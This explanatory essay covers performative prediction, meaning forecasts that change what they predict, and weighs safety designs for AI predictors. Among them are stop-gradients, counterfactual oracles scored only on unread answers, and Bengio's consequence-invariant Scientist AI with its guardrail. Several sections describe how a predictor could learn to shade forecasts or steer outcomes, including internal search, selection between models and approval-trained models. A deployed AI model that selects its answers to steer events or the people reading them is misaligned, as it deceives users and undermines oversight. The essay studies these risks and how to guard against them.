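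This makes distorted reports hard to interpret. The cautious forecaster who says 0.65 instead of 0.70 has no influence on the rain and doesn't care whether it falls. A score-seeker might give the same report for a different reason. If 0.70 were the only forecast that matched the resulting chance, and each point added to the forecast lowered that chance by half a point, its best report would also be 0.65.

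### Incentives in a diagram

Reports alone are poor evidence of what a forecaster wants, so some researchers have looked for formal criteria. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the decision and another is the agent's utility. The agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" over an event only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the event, to the utility.

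A diagram of a weather forecast has arrows from the report and the weather to the score, but no arrow from the report to the weather. A forecaster that seeks a good score therefore has no incentive to use its report to control the weather. When readers react to a forecast of whether a restaurant will close, the report can affect the closure and, through it, the score, so the forecaster could have an incentive to influence whether the restaurant closes.

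The criterion doesn't distinguish the score-seeker from the rival, because both have a path through the restaurant's closure. It also doesn't give the direction or strength of the incentive, which depend on the numbers. It applies to the honest forecaster only once someone has decided what to draw as its utility. The honest forecaster prints 0.30 whether its goal is to match the belief it held before publication or the one it will hold afterwards, but only the second goal has a path through the closure, because publication changes the later belief.

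A diagram is a good way to find out that an incentive is *absent*. If the diagram is correct and contains no path through the event, even a perfect optimizer gains nothing by influencing the event. But drawing the diagram requires knowing what the system is optimizing.

### Changing the effects of a report

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A forecaster meets this definition if its report would change when readers responded to it differently.

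Suppose the readers of the first restaurant's forecast stop reacting to it. The score-seeker changes its report from 0.15 to 0.30, which reveals that it had been shading its forecasts. The honest forecaster and the rival both stay at 0.30. Now suppose instead that readers' reactions move the correct forecast from 0.30 to 0.60. All three change their reports, but the honest forecaster does so only because the correct forecast has changed. A system can therefore pass this test for agency without selecting its reports for their effects.

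To separate honesty from score-seeking, the tester has to change how strongly the chance reacts to the forecast while keeping the same forecast correct. If each point in the forecast moves the chance by 0.4 points instead of 0.3, the score-seeker lowers its forecast from 0.15 to 0, but the honest forecaster doesn't change its forecast. The rival doesn't either, because its two interests still cancel.

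Changing the payment reveals the rival's motive. If the newspaper replaces the Brier score with a flat fee while readers continue to react, the honest forecaster still prints 0.30, the score-seeker no longer cares what it prints, and the rival now prints 1. Kenton and colleagues use a similar step to distinguish goals from means. They remove a variable's effects on everything else and check whether the system still responds to changes in how that variable comes about. The rival still responds to what determines closures when closures don't affect her pay.

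The result also depends on what counts as the system. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so by itself it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a statistical model that has stopped learning may give the same forecast however readers react, even though the process that produced it would have produced a different model for different readers.

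### Degrees of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott, James Fox and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Suppose the newspaper allows only three forecasts for the first restaurant, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, and readers react as before. The expected Brier scores are −0.201, −0.210 and −0.237. The tester imagines a chooser who picks higher-scoring forecasts more often, with probabilities proportional to e raised to β times the expected score. The tester then sets β, which controls how strongly the chooser favours high scores, to whatever value best predicts the actual forecaster. The measure is the logarithm of the probability this gives to the forecaster's behaviour, minus the logarithm of the probability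 from random guessing. (It is in effect a log score for the tester's own prediction.)

The score-seeker always prints 0.15. With a very large β, the imagined chooser does too, and the measure reaches its maximum of log 3, or about 1.10. The honest forecaster always prints 0.30. Whatever the value of β, the imagined chooser prints 0.30 with a probability of at most 0.36, compared with 0.33 for a random guess. The measure is therefore only about 0.09, so by this standard the honest forecaster hardly pursues a high score.

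If readers ignore the forecast, 0.30 has the best expected score, and all three forecasters get the full 1.10 for pursuing that score. They all get zero for the goal of closing the restaurant, even the rival who very much wants it to close, because no forecast makes closure more or less likely. The measure concerns what a system's behaviour achieves, so it can't detect a preference that the system can't act on.

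The tester must also supply a goal, or a set of goals to try. When readers react to the forecast, the rival's forecast of 0.30 does as well as possible on the goal of a high Brier score plus 0.4 points for closure. The honest forecaster's forecast does too, although that forecaster has no interest in closure. Observing both forecasters at the second restaurant would distinguish them, but only if the tester thought to check that case.

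Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt treat this as a general problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on how far its past behaviour determines what it will do in a new environment. Everitt and other colleagues took a more practical approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which measures how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. A test of that kind could show that a forecaster isn't trying very hard to be accurate, but it would not check whether the forecaster also cares about the outcome.

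## Arguments about which training methods select forecasts for their effects

A forecaster's behaviour may not reveal its goals, but an AI system's training provides further evidence. Developers usually train a predictor on records of past events. Its outputs during training can't change those records, so it can't improve its score by steering events. Whether it could still learn to steer them depends on how the developers use scores to update the system, and on what they do once people start reading its forecasts.

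### Retraining on the results of the last forecast

Suppose the newspaper forecasts closures for many similar restaurants, which all respond as before, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.3(p − 0.3). Its developers could try various reports and keep the one with the best average score. This optimizes through the response function, because each report's score reflects the report's effect on closures. They would arrive at 0.15, the performatively optimal report.

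They could instead publish a forecast, count the closures a year later, and fit the next forecast to that count. If they start at 0.8, 45% of the restaurants close, so the next forecast is 0.45. The next two forecasts are 0.345 and 0.3135. Each forecast is 70% closer to 0.30 than the one before.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced this procedure to the study of performative prediction in 2020. Treutlein and Hudson, who applied it to oracle AI in a 2023 post, explain why it leads to stable reports. In each round, the procedure selects the report that would have scored best on the latest outcomes, taking those outcomes as given. Under a strictly proper rule, that report is the actual closure rate. The process can therefore settle only on a report that produces a closure rate equal to the report.

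Retraining does not necessarily improve the score. The forecaster that started with a report of 0.15 and kept correcting it ended up with a lower expected score, so someone who watched only the average score would think the training was making it perform worse.

Trying out reports is also slow when the effects are small. Reporting 0.15 scores only 0.009 points better on average than reporting 0.30, while scores for individual restaurants vary by several tenths of a point. The developers would need about 6,000 restaurants with each report before the expected difference reached twice its standard error.

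In the bank-run example, as with the central bank's forecaster, where retraining ends up depends on the starting forecast. Retraining moves a forecast of 0.5 to 0.476, then 0.446, and eventually 0.1, while it moves a forecast of 0.7 to 0.718, then 0.738, and eventually 0.9. A forecast that starts at 0.59 also ends at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.61 ends at 0.9.

Suppose the developers take their first forecast from old records. If the records cover calm decades, the forecast starts low and the bank will probably survive. If they cover a panic, it starts high and the bank will probably fail. The records determine which fixed point the forecast reaches, and nobody has to prefer either outcome. A score-seeker, by contrast, would report 1 wherever it started.

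### Stop-gradients

Developers usually adjust a neural network in many small steps rather than refitting it from scratch. Each step is in the direction that would have improved the network's score. This direction is called the gradient, and for performative forecasts it matters what the developers take the gradient of.

Suppose the network reports 0.30 and the restaurant closes. Training adjusts the network based on how a slightly different report would have scored given that the restaurant closed. It doesn't consider whether a different report would have kept the restaurant open. Under the Brier score, a closure pushes a report of 0.30 upwards with a strength of 1.4, and a survival pushes it downwards with a strength of 0.6. When 30% of restaurants close, these pushes balance and the report stays at 0.30.

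Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a stop-gradient, after a command in machine-learning software that makes a program treat some quantity as a constant when it computes a gradient. The slope of the expected score, with the report's influence included, was

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

Applying a stop-gradient to f(p) removes the second term of the slope, which contains the influence f′(p). The remaining term is zero at a fixed point. At the fixed point of 0.30, the full slope is −0.12, which would push the report down. At 0.15, the two terms are 0.21 and −0.21, so the full slope is zero. With a stop-gradient, only the first term remains, and it pushes the report up towards 0.30.

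Small steps can also converge when full retraining doesn't. In the election where each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by 1.5 points, full corrections alternated between 52 and 49 forever. A pollster who moved only a fifth of the way to each new result would publish 52, 51.4, 51.1 and 50.95, and settle at 50.8. Close to a fixed point, full retraining converges if the slope of f is between −1 and 1, while small enough steps converge if the slope is below 1. The bank's middle fixed point of 0.6 has a slope of about 1.2, so neither method would settle there.

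A developer could easily lose the stop-gradient without noticing. Some reinforcement learning methods, which train a system by rewarding it for what its actions lead to, estimate the average score that follows each possible report and favour the report with the highest average. Treutlein and Hudson point out that such a method finds the performatively optimal report, even with the same scoring rule and outcomes. An automated search over training settings can also find it, if the search keeps whichever setting gives the lowest total loss over a long run of live forecasts. This can happen even if each network in the search has a stop-gradient, because the stop-gradient doesn't apply to the search itself.

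The same ambiguity affects regret, which measures how much better a learner could have done. At a report of 0.15, the chance of closure is 0.255, and an adviser who had said 0.255 about the same restaurants would have scored −0.190 instead of −0.201. By this measure, a report of 0.15 involves regret and 0.30 involves none. But if readers see the adviser's forecasts instead, 0.30 involves regret, because 0.15 would have scored better. Treutlein and Hudson use the first measure and prove that a learner's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average prediction error does.

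They also describe how a finished system might contain a stop-gradient. One part chooses a report to match the current belief, and another updates the belief to match the report. At a fixed point, neither part can improve its own result. An agent could also reach a fixed point if it used causal decision theory and thought that its report had no causal effect on the event.

Such an oracle may still be unsafe. Its forecasts change the world when people read them, and Treutlein and Hudson warn that it may influence outcomes while finding a fixed point. They prefer an oracle that forecasts only what it can't affect. If an oracle must forecast other things, they prefer one with a stop-gradient, because its reports are honest and it doesn't optimize its choice among fixed points.

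### How a predictor might learn to steer

In a 2019 story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, a company builds the Predict-O-Matic, a machine for predicting everything from the weather to politics. An intern objects that people will act on its answers. If several answers would each come true if the machine gave it, the machine has to settle on one of them somehow, and its answer will affect what happens.

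Retraining can select a forecast through something as ordinary as the starting value. But the training described so far determines only which changes the developers make to a system, and the resulting system might still work in a way they didn't intend. Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to select forecasts for their effects even if no gradient runs through those effects.

One route is internal search. The predictor might, by design or because it learned to, compare the expected scores of several reports before giving one. If it also accurately predicts how readers will react to each report, it will find 0.15 for the restaurant.

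Developers might also select between whole models. Suppose a company runs 20 forecasting models and each year replaces the worst half with copies of the best. A model that happens to understate the risk of closure gets slightly better scores and is copied more often. Models whose forecasts steer the outcome therefore become more common, even though no individual model compares possible reports. Competition between companies could have the same effect if customers buy the forecasts with the best record.

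The third route is generalization, meaning how a system behaves in situations unlike those in its training. On historical data, a system that tries to match the chance of each event gives the same answers as one that tries to get a good score, so training can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only when people begin to read the forecasts. The last route is that developers may build powerful systems by some process other than gradient-based training, to which arguments about gradients would not apply.

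How bad the result could be depends on how much influence the predictor has. Hudson's extreme worry, that dead people are more predictable than live ones, comes from a 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A newspaper's restaurant forecaster couldn't cause deaths through its forecasts, and when a predictor's influence is small, its internal search would have to be quite precise to gain anything.

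### The case that predictors are indifferent

In *FAQ*, which is about "goal agnosticism", the pseudonymous writer porby argues that ordinary predictive training works against selecting forecasts for their effects. Roughly, a system is goal agnostic if nobody could describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of coming from a dangerous optimizer. A language model can play a character who wants things, but only when its input calls for that character.

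Suppose a language model could make a text easier to continue by slightly favouring one word now. If two words are equally likely, an honest prediction has an expected log loss of 0.693. Giving one of them a probability of 0.6 raises the loss to 0.714. Training penalizes the model for this immediately but never rewards it for the easier continuation, because the training text is fixed whatever the model predicts. porby makes the same point, that the optimizer responds to the harm of such behaviour but not to its value. If developers instead rewarded a model for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, the later gains could outweigh the early loss.

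The breadth of training is another reason. Suppose a model learns to predict one player of ordinary chess and one of antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If the preference for losing pieces affects its predictions for ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training removes the effect. A model trained on millions of people, programs and physical records has to keep every such preference conditional on its input, because hardly any goal is common to all these sources.

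In the comments on the *FAQ*, porby compares a system that performs Bayesian inference (the standard way of updating probabilities on evidence) with one that *wants* to perform it. The second might gather resources to do more inference. The first has no reason to, even if it is equally good at the task.

This is a strong argument against steering that makes training predictions worse. Its implications for Hudson's route through generalization are less clear, since a system that seeks a good score on historical data has nothing to gain from bad predictions there, so training does not penalize it. porby replies that such a goal would have to appear gradually, and that training would remove it while the system was still too weak to recognize when it was in training. That seems plausible for a goal that interferes with prediction, but it is harder to see what would remove a goal that produces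 exactly the right predictions until deployment.

porby accepts that predictions about the predictor's own influence could in principle leave it free to choose, but thinks the context almost always narrows the answer. A harmful pattern would also need the system to lean the same way across many different contexts. Against a hidden plan, this is reassuring. For the bank, though, it leaves the matter open, because forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally honest and something has to determine which one the newspaper prints.

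John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered a different defence. The machine's model of the world might include an accurate predictor called the Predict-O-Matic without identifying that predictor as itself. Such a machine wouldn't use its answers to influence the world. But it could still learn that depositors withdraw their money when the Predict-O-Matic expects a run. To predict the depositors, it would have to predict the Predict-O-Matic, and the simplest way to do that may be to reuse its own calculations. It would then be solving for a fixed point, though not necessarily preferring one fixed point to another.

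Most AI products are not plain predictors. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI design, objects that developers train current models to please users, and so to "care" about the consequences of their outputs. Training on human approval selects answers for their effect on the people who rate them. porby suspects that such training moves models only slightly away from the ideal, but concedes that competition rewards tools that act more like agents.

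### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Developers who don't want to rely on how training generalizes could prevent a report's effects from influencing its score. According to Hudson, concern about oracles whose predictions affect outcomes began with a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. Their design does this by scoring an oracle only when no one reads its answer.

To use it, the newspaper could have a random device lock away each forecast with a 1 in 100 chance after the oracle files it. Nobody reads a locked forecast, and the oracle later receives the Brier score for it. Otherwise, the newspaper prints the forecast and the oracle receives a flat score, whatever happens to the restaurant. The oracle can't tell in advance whether a forecast will be locked away, so its best report is the chance that the restaurant closes when nobody reads the forecast. The printed forecasts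 may affect many restaurants, but those effects don't change the oracle's score.

The drawback is that the oracle forecasts what would happen if its forecast were not published. In the first election example, it would report 52, which is correct only if nobody publishes it. If officials respond to a predicted wave of infections by ordering social distancing, the oracle would report that a wave is certain, and no wave would come. That report is useful as a warning, but readers would be mistaken to treat it as a forecast of what will happen now that it has been published.

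The oracle must also be unable to influence the random device, because it may prefer one outcome. Brier scores are never above 0, so the oracle would always prefer to have its forecast printed if printed forecasts earned a flat 0, and locked away if they earned −1. The oracle must also maximize the score of each forecast separately. If it maximized its total score, it could use the 99 printed forecasts to make the restaurant in the hundredth case easier to predict, for example by changing where the whole town eats. Finally, the scheme wastes the forecasts it locks away. A newspaper might accept losing one restaurant forecast in 100, but officials might be less willing to lock away a warning about a pandemic.

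### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to keep forecasts readable while ensuring that their consequences never influence training. Its main component, the Predictor, estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and a fixed body of data.

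The data distinguish facts from claims. If a website announces that a restaurant is about to close, the data record only that the announcement was made, and the Predictor has to estimate from all the evidence whether it is true. This is meant to let the Predictor learn about people's goals and lies without copying them.

The Predictor's training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of what its deployed answers cause, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. This rules out reinforcement learning on later events. It also rules out keeping whichever version made the smallest errors after release, since that could favour steering. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, say more simply that the Predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change doesn't improve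 its training objective.

Developers may still add later events to the data when they retrain the Predictor. By itself, that would resemble the retraining that led to 0.1 or 0.9 in the bank example. Bengio and colleagues keep the result from depending on the training history by treating a published report as an intervention, something set from outside whose effects the Predictor has to estimate. The Predictor should give a 0.476 chance of a run if the newspaper prints 0.5, and a 0.9 chance if it prints 0.9. Supposing that the newspaper prints a number should change the Predictor's probabilities for future events but not for past ones, and no training signal may flow back through the printed number. The Predictor therefore learns the response function as it would any other fact.

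Ordinary computer code outside the Predictor then searches for a fixed point to publish, meaning a number that the Predictor would still give after the newspaper printed it. For the bank it would find 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and it has to choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there is no fixed point, it can take the number that comes closest. In the election where the candidate's volunteers go home after any forecast above 51%, that number is 51%, which is one percentage point away from what the Predictor would give after it was printed.

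The system as a whole therefore selects forecasts for their effects, and a rule that favours the bank's survival is effectively a preference about outcomes. That preference belongs to the designers and is written down where others can inspect it. The Predictor only supplies the estimates. Another rule, the guardrail, withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor.

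Bengio and colleagues also formalize consequence-invariance using symmetry. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the initial assumptions, swapping their labels throughout should not change how training treats a Predictor. Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step to the right, that becomes the actual probability. A Predictor could drive the counter to +5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the counter is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. A Predictor that treats left and right alike can't do this, because any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It could still hold the counter at 0, which is its own mirror image.

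A preference for predictable outcomes might go undetected in the same way. A score-seeker under the Brier score gains equally from making rain certain and from making it impossible, so swapping the labels "rain" and "no rain" wouldn't reveal the preference. The plainly worded ban on rewarding consequences does rule out training a Predictor to prefer predictable outcomes. Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how this ban relates to the symmetry for future work.

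### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even training with no reward for steering could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an accepted amount, compared with giving no answers at all. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss and prove that

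probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is an average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, that limit is one in a million.

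The main question is whether the two numbers are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually needs many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, where harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

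They stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption, because if one Predictor in 1,000 held the single mistaken belief that conversation can't hurt anybody, all 10,000 judgments could go wrong together, and the share would be nearer to one in 1,000. They allow for this kind of problem in their appendix, where they note that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalizes.

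Consequence-invariance gives a reason for optimism about C, but not a proof. No training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only through an accidental link with something it does reward, such as coherence. Nobody can currently compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

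The bound also hardly applies to ordinary shading. A Predictor that reported 0.15 for the restaurant instead of 0.30 would not count as dangerous, because one such misleading forecast doesn't cause the kind of harm in question. The training target, the posterior, should prevent shading, because it has the lowest possible loss and contains no separate policy for what to report. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, under assumptions that Bengio and colleagues defend informally.

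Even a perfect Predictor would be safe only if its data contained enough information to recognize the relevant dangers, and if the risks from many individually acceptable answers didn't add up to an unacceptable one. The argument also depends on nobody having chosen the data or the initial assumptions to steer the result. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, groups of Predictors that interact, or agents built around a Predictor. A Predictor might also contain knowledge that it can't express in words, which the design addresses only in part. Bengio and colleagues state what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they don't give a finished method for it.

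Lu and Bengio go further by saying that the design "removes incentives" to manipulate people. This is true of the training objective, but whether the trained system has a tendency to manipulate people is a separate question, which C and R are supposed to settle. Lu and Bengio are more cautious in their recommendation, which is to combine the Predictor with independent checks, monitoring and human approval.

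### Objections to Scientist AI

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, doubts that a pure predictor would be safe or competitive. Someone who asked it how to cure cancer might receive a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the work. The guardrail in the 2026 design partly answers this concern, since it should withhold the plan if the Predictor identifies it as dangerous. The post also argues that a system that can't seek out information will fall behind those that can. Bengio and colleagues would let the outside code run searches and use other tools, which may narrow the gap, but their safety argument doesn't cover fully agentic versions.

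The post's most serious objection for performative forecasts is that nobody can work out what causes what from passive data without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for instance that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author thought this would produce an index of existing human knowledge rather than a scientist.

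A response function is a causal claim of this kind. Suppose a newspaper's archive shows that 80% of restaurants closed after a gloomy forecast and 20% after a cheerful one. The forecasts may have driven customers away, or the newspaper may have been good at spotting restaurants in trouble. A Predictor that learned from the archive could not separate the forecasts' effect from the newspaper's skill, and the outside code would then look for fixed points of the wrong function. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the data. The newspaper could do this by varying its forecasts at random for a while, but it would meanwhile be printing probabilities it didn't believe.

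## Laboratory experiments with people paid for stated probabilities

Economists vary how they pay people for stated probabilities, keep the event the same, and see whether the reports change. Most of these experiments use dice or urns with known chances, so the experimenters can tell when a report is wrong.

### Picking a row from a table of payments

Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, turned the Brier score into a list of lotteries people could choose from. Their 301 subjects were current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Each subject read 30 descriptions of possible results from rolling two ten-sided dice, such as "a number from 1 to 25", and picked one row from a 149-row table for each description.

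Row 30, for example, paid 1,440 CFA francs if the event happened and 3,840 if it didn't. Those are the payments for a report of 20% under a Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 4,000 francs (about $9). Row 75, equivalent to a report of 50%, paid 3,000 francs either way.

In the basic group, subjects overstated small chances and understated large ones, as risk-averse people should under this rule. Six other groups faced one change each:

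| Change | Reports compared with the basic group |
|---|---|
| Ten times the pay | Closer to 50% |
| The same high pay, but imaginary, with a flat fee of 3,000 francs | Closer to the true chances, but noisier |
| A bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happened | Lower for likely events |
| A bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happened | Lower still |
| 2,000 francs to keep or bet on the event at even money | Lower for likely events |
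| The same, but a winning bet paid four times the amount staked | Lower still |

The top payment in the high-pay group was slightly more than a month's starting salary for a graduate, and it made the reports less accurate.

In the bonus groups, subjects who stood to receive 8,000 francs if an event happened reported lower probabilities when the event was likely, whereas wishful thinking would have raised their reports. A low report pays more when the event doesn't happen, so they were using it as insurance against losing the bonus. With the smaller bonus, a report of 25% guaranteed a total of 3,750 francs whatever the dice showed, so risk aversion should have pulled reports towards 25%. Armantier and Treich found that reports moved in that direction, but not as far as the theory implied.

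The betting groups also only partly behaved as the theory predicts. At even money, anyone who bets only part of the 2,000 francs should report 50% whatever she believes. Subjects did bet more on likelier events and hedged by reporting lower probabilities, but their reports still rose with the true chance.

Some of the inaccuracy came from how the chances were described rather than the payments. Armantier and Treich described the same ten chances in three ways: as a range of numbers, as a sum of two dice, and as a coin toss between two ranges. Reports were least accurate for the sums and most accurate for the simple ranges, although the chances and payments were identical. Armantier and Treich suggest that subjects treated the harder descriptions as if the odds were unknown, and disliked not knowing them. Subjects may also have miscalculated the chances.

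### Insuring a move in a game

Economists who study games often ask players to predict each other's moves, and pay them both for playing and for predicting. Each player therefore has a stake in the moves they are predicting, apart from the payment for accuracy. In *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether players take advantage of this, using nine treatments with 282 students in London and Copenhagen.

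Suppose two players each choose A or B and get $10 if they match. Each gets another $10 for correctly guessing the other's choice. A player who chooses A and guesses A gets $20 or nothing, but one who chooses A and guesses B is certain of $10. If her utility is the square root of the money she gets, she should take the certain $10 unless she is more than about 71% sure that the other player will choose A. She can therefore choose A because she thinks the other player probably will too, yet guess B.

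The London experiment used a less transparent game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Sixty students guessed how many of nine others would return a first mover's cooperation, then decided whether to cooperate as first mover themselves. Cooperating paid 14 points if the other player returned it and 7 if not, while refusing paid a safe 10. Half the students received payment for both tasks, so a student nervous about cooperating could insure herself by guessing that few others would cooperate. For the rest, a random draw at the end selected either the game or the guess for payment, so a gain on one could not make up for a loss on the other.

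The two groups behaved alike. Blanco and colleagues (2008) concluded in an earlier version of the paper that hedging was not a serious concern in such experiments.

The experimenters changed their minds after running the A-or-B game in Copenhagen. When both tasks paid, a sizeable share of players guessed the opposite of their own choice, and many explained in a questionnaire afterwards that they had done so as insurance. Others saw that they could insure themselves this way but preferred to gamble. Some expected other players to insure themselves and chose their own moves accordingly, so paying for predictions changed the behaviour that players were predicting.

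Selecting one task at random reduced these contradictory choices but didn't eliminate them. A few players still chose one letter and guessed the other, because this made one of their two answers right and gave them a known 50% chance of winning. Blanco and colleagues conclude that hedging is a problem mainly when the opportunity is very prominent. But the Copenhagen game also offered a stronger incentive to hedge than the London one, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference was due to prominence.

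### Paying in chances instead of money

The binarized scoring rule is meant to stop attitudes to risk from affecting reports. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, use the score to set a forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of her payment.

Suppose the prize is $8 and she reports 0.7 for rain. The next day, the experimenter calculates her Brier loss, which is 0.09 if it rained and 0.49 if it didn't. A computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she wins the $8 if the number is higher than her loss. Her chance of winning is 91% if it rained and 51% if it didn't. If her credence in rain is 0.7, her overall chance of winning is 79%.

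The cautious forecaster who shaded her report from 0.7 to 0.65 has no reason to do so under this rule, because it would lower her chance of winning to 78.75% with no benefit. She either wins $8 or doesn't, so how much she values money affects how badly she wants to win but not which report is best. Hossain and Okui prove that honest reporting is optimal for anyone who always prefers a higher chance of the prize, including people who don't maximize expected utility. They acknowledge that the rule fails if the forecaster has another stake in the event.

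One experiment compared a binarized scoring rule with the ordinary Brier rule. In it, 153 students at Hokkaido University reported the chance of drawing a certain colour from an urn of 100 balls. They knew how many balls of each colour there were. After ten practice rounds, each student played one paid round under each rule. The root-mean-square error was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the ordinary one. Risk aversion was associated with distorted reports only under the ordinary rule.

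Each student had used both rules, which might have influenced the comparison. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave each subject only one rule and found that the results held.

### Explaining the payment makes reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule makes people report honestly. If it does, people who can see how the rule works should report more accurately than people who can't.

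The experiment used 299 undergraduates in Pittsburgh, divided into five groups. In each of ten rounds, a subject learned the chance that a computer had picked a red urn and not a blue one, say 8 in 10. She then had to report the chance that the urn was red, which she had just been told. The prize was $8, and every group heard that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning it. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment. These are the results for four of them, for urns with a chance other than 50%:

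| What subjects learned about the payment | False reports | Shifted towards 50% | Shifted towards the nearer of 0 and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 20% | 6% | 11% |
| A verbal description of the procedure | 28% | 11% | 13% |
| Both chances of winning for any report | 53% | 28% | 17% |
| Both chances, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 40% | 17% | 16% |

When the chance of red is 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, which costs 8 cents on average. It is easy to see why people might do it anyway. An honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, while a report of 0.7 wins 91% and 51% of the time. Giving up 5 points to gain 15 looks worthwhile to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue.

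The same thing happened when subjects had to form their own opinion. They watched the computer draw balls from the chosen urn and updated their reports. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, 12% of reports in the group that saw the two chances were exactly 50%, compared with 3% in the group without details. In a separate online comparison that used ordinary Brier payments instead of the binarized rule, details of the payment also raised the rate of false reports, from 26% to 39%, again for chances other than 50%.

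These distortions can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which students add numbers and then estimate their rank in a group of four. Among students who didn't see the details of the payment, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among students who did see the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

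### A taste for even chances or a mistake

Subjects who report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe may prefer to have similar chances of winning whichever urn comes up. Or they may only want the highest overall chance of winning, but fail to work out which report gives it. In the first case they are deliberately choosing between lotteries, and in the second they are trying to do so but making a mistake.

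In the group without details, four-fifths of reports were correct, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people didn't understand the question. By comparing groups, Danz and colleagues attribute 38% of the false reports among subjects who saw both chances to the task itself, and about 25% to difficulty in combining the two chances into one. They attribute the other 37% to something else about the incentives, such as a preference for even chances.

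The 25% comes from the calculator group, which is the best test of the two readings because the calculator does the combining. But the calculator mostly helped subjects who did well on a test of careful reasoning, so some of the others probably kept making the mistake. The remaining 37% is therefore an upper estimate of how much a preference for even chances explains.

In another treatment, Danz and colleagues didn't ask for a forecast. They offered 162 people eleven pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue in each pair, with the same winning chances as reports of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. They also told people the chance that the red ticket would count. When that chance was 20%, at most 30% of people chose the best pair, and 51% chose a pair with more equal winning chances. When it was 30%, at most 43% chose the best pair. People evidently miss the best pair because of how they choose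 between lotteries, not because of how they feel about stating a belief. However, this treatment can't distinguish a preference for even chances from bad arithmetic, because both would lead to the same choice.

The subjects' own explanations give mixed evidence. One self-described risk-averse subject kept reporting 50% because it gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. Another thought 75% was the best chance available, which is false unless the urns are equally likely. Of those who saw the details, 70% agreed they had always given their most accurate guess, but only 15% had reported the correct chance in every round. Many apparently didn't think they were shading their reports.

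Subjects in the fifth group started without details, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their report had earned. For urns with a chance other than 50%, the share of false reports rose from 20% in the first two rounds to 41% in the last two. In those last two rounds, 28% of reports were too extreme and only 9% had shifted towards 50%. A preference for even chances can't explain the extreme reports, although Danz and colleagues count the rise as more evidence of a pull towards 50%. Perhaps subjects noticed that a more extreme report would have earned them a better chance of winning, which is true in hindsight whenever the likelier urn comes up.

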